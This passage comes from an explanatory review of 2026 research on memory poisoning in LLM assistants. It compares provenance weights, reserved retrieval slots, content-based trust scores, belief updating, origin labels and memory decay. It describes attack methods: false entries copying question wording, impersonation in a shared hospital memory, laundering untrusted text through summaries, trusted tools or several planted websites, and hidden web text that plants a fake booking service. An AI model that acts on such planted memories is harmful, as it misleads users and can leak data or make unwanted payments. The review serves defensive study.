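The other terms include the memory's age and how useful it has been. The trust value depends only on the channel the memory came through. It is 0 for untrusted channels such as websites and tool output, 0.5 for unknown channels, 0.7 for the user's own conversations, and higher for administrator and system entries. In the poisoning test, the genuine conversations had a trust value of 0.7 and the false entries had 0.

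If the other terms are equal, a genuine memory outranks a false one as long as its advantage in trust is larger than the false one's advantage in similarity:

w_t · 0.7 > w_s · (similarity of false entry − similarity of genuine entry)

Dividing by w_s gives the largest similarity gap that trust can make up for:

largest gap = 0.7 · w_t / w_s

Aegis shipped with w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60, so provenance could overcome a similarity gap of at most 0.175. But the false entries copied the wording of the questions, which put their similarity scores 0.32 above those of the genuine evidence. They therefore usually ranked higher, and accuracy with the shipped weight was 0.317, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.300 without any provenance weight.

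### What a stronger weight removed

Karunanidhi then raised w_t to 0.35 and lowered w_s to 0.45, which increased the largest gap to 0.544. A false entry now ranked first for only 2% of questions, and accuracy rose to 0.475, but false entries still made up 8.8% of the retrieved entries.

Every untrusted entry in this test was false, so Karunanidhi created two more realistic stores. In one, about 19% of the entries were harmless conversations that had arrived through untrusted channels, so only about 6% of the untrusted entries were false. The other had no poisoned entries, but the evidence needed to answer the questions had come from untrusted channels.

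| Contents of the store | Accuracy without provenance weight | With w_t = 0.15 | With w_t = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All untrusted entries false | 0.300 | 0.317 | 0.475 |
| Most untrusted entries harmless | 0.3167 | not tested | 0.7000 |
| Needed evidence untrusted, no poison | 0.8583 | not tested | 0.0417 |

The improvement to 0.7000 is partly an artefact. None of the harmless untrusted entries contained an answer, so removing them also removed distractions.

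The collapse to 0.0417 follows from the formula. With the stronger weight, if the evidence for a question comes from a website and has a similarity of 0.5, it scores 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225. An irrelevant memory from the user's own conversations, with a similarity of 0, scores 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245, so it ranks higher. In the test, the system retrieved none of the needed evidence for any of the 120 questions. The assistant almost always admitted that it didn't know, which is at least safer than giving a confident false answer.

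Few real assistants will get all their evidence from untrusted channels. But Karunanidhi estimates that if 10% of the evidence is untrusted, the assistant loses about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer. An assistant that books travel could lose much more, because flight times, prices and opening hours come from websites or tools. An attacker could also exploit the rule by getting a useful source classified as untrusted.

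Karunanidhi concludes that no weight in this formula works well. The experiments tested only two weights, but the formula supports the conclusion. Suppose a website makes a true statement, and an attacker's website makes a false one whose wording is more similar to the question. Both have a trust value of 0, so any weight strong enough to push the false statement out of the results will push out the true one too.

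### Reserved places

Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many untrusted memories the system retrieves, instead of lowering their scores. For example, the system could reserve three of the 15 places for the most relevant untrusted memories and fill the other 12 from trusted channels. This contribution cap applies to all untrusted sources together, so an attacker could never fill more than three places. The most relevant untrusted memories would always be retrieved, however many trusted memories there were.

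Karunanidhi has not built or tested this. The experiments suggest that the limit would be hard to choose. With no defence, the attack filled three of the 15 places, so a limit of three would have removed no false entries. The false entries were also more similar to the questions than the true untrusted ones, so they would have taken all three places. A limit of one would have cut the false entries' share of the places from 20% to about 7%. But in the store whose evidence was untrusted, untrusted memories normally filled about half the places, so a limit of one could leave out facts that the assistant needed to combine.

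An operator could allow each website or sender only one of the reserved places, so that no single source could fill them through repetition. An attacker with three websites could still get around that limit, just as spammers get around caps by opening more accounts.

### Trust scores based on content

Other designs from 2026 try to judge the content of a memory as well as its origin. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested one on an assistant that looks up hospital records and shares one memory among all its users. The attacker, an ordinary user, tried to make the assistant confuse two patients by claiming that one patient's data had moved to the other's number. A language model and some fixed checks gave each new memory a trust score between 0 and 1. The score declined as the memory aged, and the system ignored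 memories that scored below a threshold.

The scores depended heavily on which language model did the checking. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 memories it considered, so it learned nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 memories, 54 of them poisoned, and gave each a perfect score of 1. A retrieval filter with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore have removed none of the poisoned memories. Both models are old, and a newer one might make fewer mistakes, but its scores would still be based on text the attacker wrote.

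Genuine memories gave better protection in the same study. When GPT-4o-mini started with an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time. When it started with six genuine memories, two of them about the same patient, the attack succeeded less than 7% of the time. The system retrieved only three memories for each question, and most of those were genuine. When it retrieved ten, the attack succeeded 38% of the time. In Karunanidhi's test, the store also contained genuine evidence, but this gave little protection, probably because the false entries copied the questions closely.

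Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested a rule that prevents confident wording from raising the trust in a doubtful source. The memory stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as which database a project uses. Each report about the fact has a reliability:

reliability = the lower of (trust in the channel, confidence of the wording)

A program that judged reports by wording alone gave an average reliability of 0.96 to confident false reports, such as "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB", and 0.25 to hedged ones. Under the rule, the same confident report gets 0.2 if it comes from a website with a trust of 0.2.

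If a fact has only two possible values, a report with reliability r multiplies the odds of the value it supports by

r / (1 − r)

A report multiplies the odds that its claim is true by 9 if its reliability is 0.9, by 1 if it is 0.5 and by 0.25 if it is 0.2. A report with a reliability of 0.2 therefore makes its own claim less likely, and an attacker gains nothing by repeating it. But at a reliability of 0.6, each report multiplies the odds by 1.5, so 22 false reports outweigh four true ones with a reliability of 0.9.

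In Singh's simulation, 50 false reports through a channel with a trust of 0.2 never overturned a belief based on four trusted reports. The same reports always overturned it when the memory kept the newest value, went by the majority or favored confident wording. The protection held for any number of false reports if the channel's trust was at most 0.5, and failed above about 0.55.

The same arithmetic can also make the memory reject true corrections from honest sources with low trust. When true corrections came through a channel with a trust of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. If a project changes its database and the only notice is on a website, the memory will keep the old value, even if more notices of the same kind follow. The results also depend on trust values that Singh assigned in advance, and the tests used artificial data.

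### How a false memory loses its origin

All these rules fail if an attacker can make text from a website look as though it came from somewhere else. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls this *laundering*. It differs from reputation laundering, in which an account earns trust and then abuses it, because here the attacker hides where a piece of text came from. Louck describes three ways to do this:

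- **The assistant's own summary.** A web page says that whenever someone mentions backups, the customer list should go to a certain address. The assistant summarises the page in its own words and saves the summary as its own note.
- **A trusted tool.** The attacker puts the text somewhere that a trusted tool will read it, and the tool passes it on.
- **Manufactured agreement.** The attacker plants the same claim on several websites, so that it appears to have independent support. This is the same trick as using Sybil accounts to fake source diversity.

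In Singh's tests, sending the false reports through a trusted tool raised the attack's success from 0% back to 100%.

Louck's solution records the origin of each memory when the assistant writes it, and gives anything derived from that memory the lowest level of trust among its sources. A summary of a web page therefore remains untrusted however the assistant words it, and so does the output of a trusted tool that has processed untrusted text.

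The label determines which memories can cause consequential actions, such as making a payment, changing a setting or sending data, but not which memories the assistant retrieves. An untrusted memory can cause such an action only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the relevant detail, such as the account number, or if the user approves that specific action. A company's supplier register and its bank would count as independent, but two services from the same vendor would not.

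Louck's proofs concern a small mathematical model of an assistant, with room for three memories, at most two sessions and a requirement of two confirmations. A program checked every state the model can reach. An attacker can cause a forbidden action if the assistant decides what to trust from a memory's content, or from a record of its derivation that laundering can break, or if it doesn't fix the memory's origin when the memory is written. If the assistant fixes the origin at that point and also requires the confirmations, none of the 3,270 reachable states contains a forbidden action.

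Louck also gives an argument that covers assistants with any number of memories and sessions. A program checked the argument's main step on the small model, but the extension to larger models is a proof by hand. More importantly, all of this assumes that the origin labels are correct. This assumption fails if the system records a company's pre-filled prompt as the user's own message.

Experiments with eight language models from six companies agreed with the theory. The table shows how often the assistant carried out the action the attacker wanted.

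| What the defence relies on | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 68% |
| Whether the text looks trustworthy | 0% | 68% |
| The record of what each memory derives from | 0% | 47% |
| Origin fixed at writing, plus confirmations | 0% | 0% |

The last defence allowed every legitimate action that had the required confirmations, and asked the user about the others. The frequency of these interruptions in practice is unknown, because it depends on how often two independent trusted sources exist. In a smaller test, an attacker who controlled two such sources succeeded 67% of the time, and requiring a third confirmation stopped these attacks.

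Louck's method does not stop false answers. An assistant that uses it could still wrongly tell someone they have 15 playlists, or recommend the company that planted itself as a trusted source, because neither is a consequential action. But the method avoids the collapse that Karunanidhi observed, since the assistant can still read untrusted evidence. If labels that spread to every summary also lowered a memory's rank, an assistant that often reads the web could end up ignoring most of its notes. Origin labels are therefore more useful for deciding what a memory can make an assistant do than for deciding whether the assistant can see it.

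### Old truths and dormant poison

Many memory systems also give less weight to older entries. *Generative Agents*, an early system of simulated characters, scored memories by how recent, important and relevant they were, according to *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026). MemoryBank let memories fade along a curve modelled on human forgetting, and strengthened a memory each time it was recalled.

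There are good reasons for an assistant to forget old information. After a user moves house, for example, deliveries should no longer go to the old address. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) found that assistants relied substantially on memories that later events had made invalid, and that their performance generally declined as the history grew from weeks to three months.

Age is a poor guide to whether a memory is still true, because some facts, such as an appointment, expire in a day, while others, such as an allergy, may last a lifetime. *Caching for the Future* (2026) reports tests in which applying one rate of decay to every memory did worse than ignoring time, because it penalised lasting facts along with temporary ones. The alternative is to give each type of memory its own rate of decay.

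The way a system measures age also matters. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a decay rule that counts the time t since the system last successfully retrieved a memory, and removes or archives the memory once its weight falls below a threshold. The rule uses a Weibull curve:

weight = e^(−(t/η)^κ)

Here η sets how long memories last and κ sets the shape of the curve. If η is 30 days, κ is 1 and the threshold is 0.1, a memory disappears after 69 days without being retrieved. If a user mentions a penicillin allergy in January and doesn't ask about medicine again until June, the assistant will have forgotten it. But a planted recommendation for a travel company stays if the assistant retrieves it every 30 days, because its value never falls below 0.37 and the rule doesn't check whether memories are true.

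A poisoned memory can also go unused until its subject comes up. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a web page plants a fake emergency booking service in an assistant's memory. The assistant recommends the service a month later, when the user's flight is cancelled. Holding new memories back for a day would do little against this attack, because nothing suspicious happens during that day. In Louck's tests, attacks on undefended assistants succeeded 51–61% of the time even after up to eight unrelated sessions, while origin labels worked equally well after any delay.

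Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with its source, a risk score and a note of whether the user has confirmed it. If a new memory contradicts an old one, the assistant would ask the user instead of overwriting it. This would help with both the January allergy and the fake booking service, as long as the old memory is still stored.

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, combine usefulness, harm and origin in one score for assistants on small devices:

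score = (expected value − λ · expected harm) / size in bytes

The constant λ sets how much harm counts. The expected harm is higher if a memory comes from outside, resembles an instruction or is too specific to an old task. When storage is full, the device deletes the memories with the lowest scores. This reduced the memory's peak size from 287 to 107 kilobytes and the success rate of planted instructions from 75% to zero, without reducing accuracy on ordinary tasks. A version that scored memories only by expected value kept the planted instructions, because the attacker had written them to look useful. Like other rules that detect instructions, this one might work less well against plain false statements.

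Permanent deletion is risky when the system can't be sure which memories are false or out of date. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) recommends that operators make both keeping and deleting memories auditable and reversible where possible. Archiving an old memory instead of deleting it would let the user recover the record of the allergy. It would also let an investigator find out when a false entry arrived and which later notes came from it.

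### What defences cost when nobody attacks

Most conversations are not attacks, so a defence mostly processes harmless text. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured the drawbacks of four simple defences under these conditions. Each run covered five long conversations, with 750 messages and 255 questions in total, and Bhowmik repeated every run three times. The table shows the additional computing as extra tokens.

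| Defence | Harmless text it removed | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Search for typical attack phrases | None | 0% |
| Check that each message came from the user | None | 0% |
| Language model checks each message before storage | 0.4% of messages | 1.5% |
| Language model checks each retrieved memory | 2.2% of memories | 3.0% |
| All four | 0.4% of messages and 1.3% of memories | 4.5% |

None of the defences reduced accuracy by a detectable amount. But the margins of error were between 2.4 and 4.6 percentage points, so a drop of one or two points could have gone unnoticed.

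Accuracy scores also understated the harm. The check on retrieved memories withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. An annotator reviewed 50 of these removals and found that the memory's content did not justify 48 of them. Of those 48, 26 had removed something relevant to the question. Only three of the 26 turned a correct answer into a wrong one, perhaps because the assistant often had other memories to work from, which it might not have for a user with a short history.

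The check on retrieved memories probably made more mistakes because it received only a short extract, without the question or the original conversation. It also ran again each time the assistant retrieved a memory, so an error about one memory could affect many answers. Bhowmik suggests giving the check the question and the original message, which would use more tokens.

An earlier version of the study reported that this check reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later found that 2.9 of those points came from using different language models for the defended and undefended assistants. Even with the same model, small differences in what the assistant stored could change the results. In one conversation, accuracy rose nine points with a defence that had not removed anything.

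The provenance check did not reduce accuracy, but that result means little because the conversations contained no information about origin and the check treated every message as the user's. Karunanidhi's store of untrusted evidence is a better test of how much a provenance weight can reduce accuracy, because accuracy collapsed there without any attack. Before choosing such a weight, an operator should find out how many of its users' questions depend on text from websites and tools.
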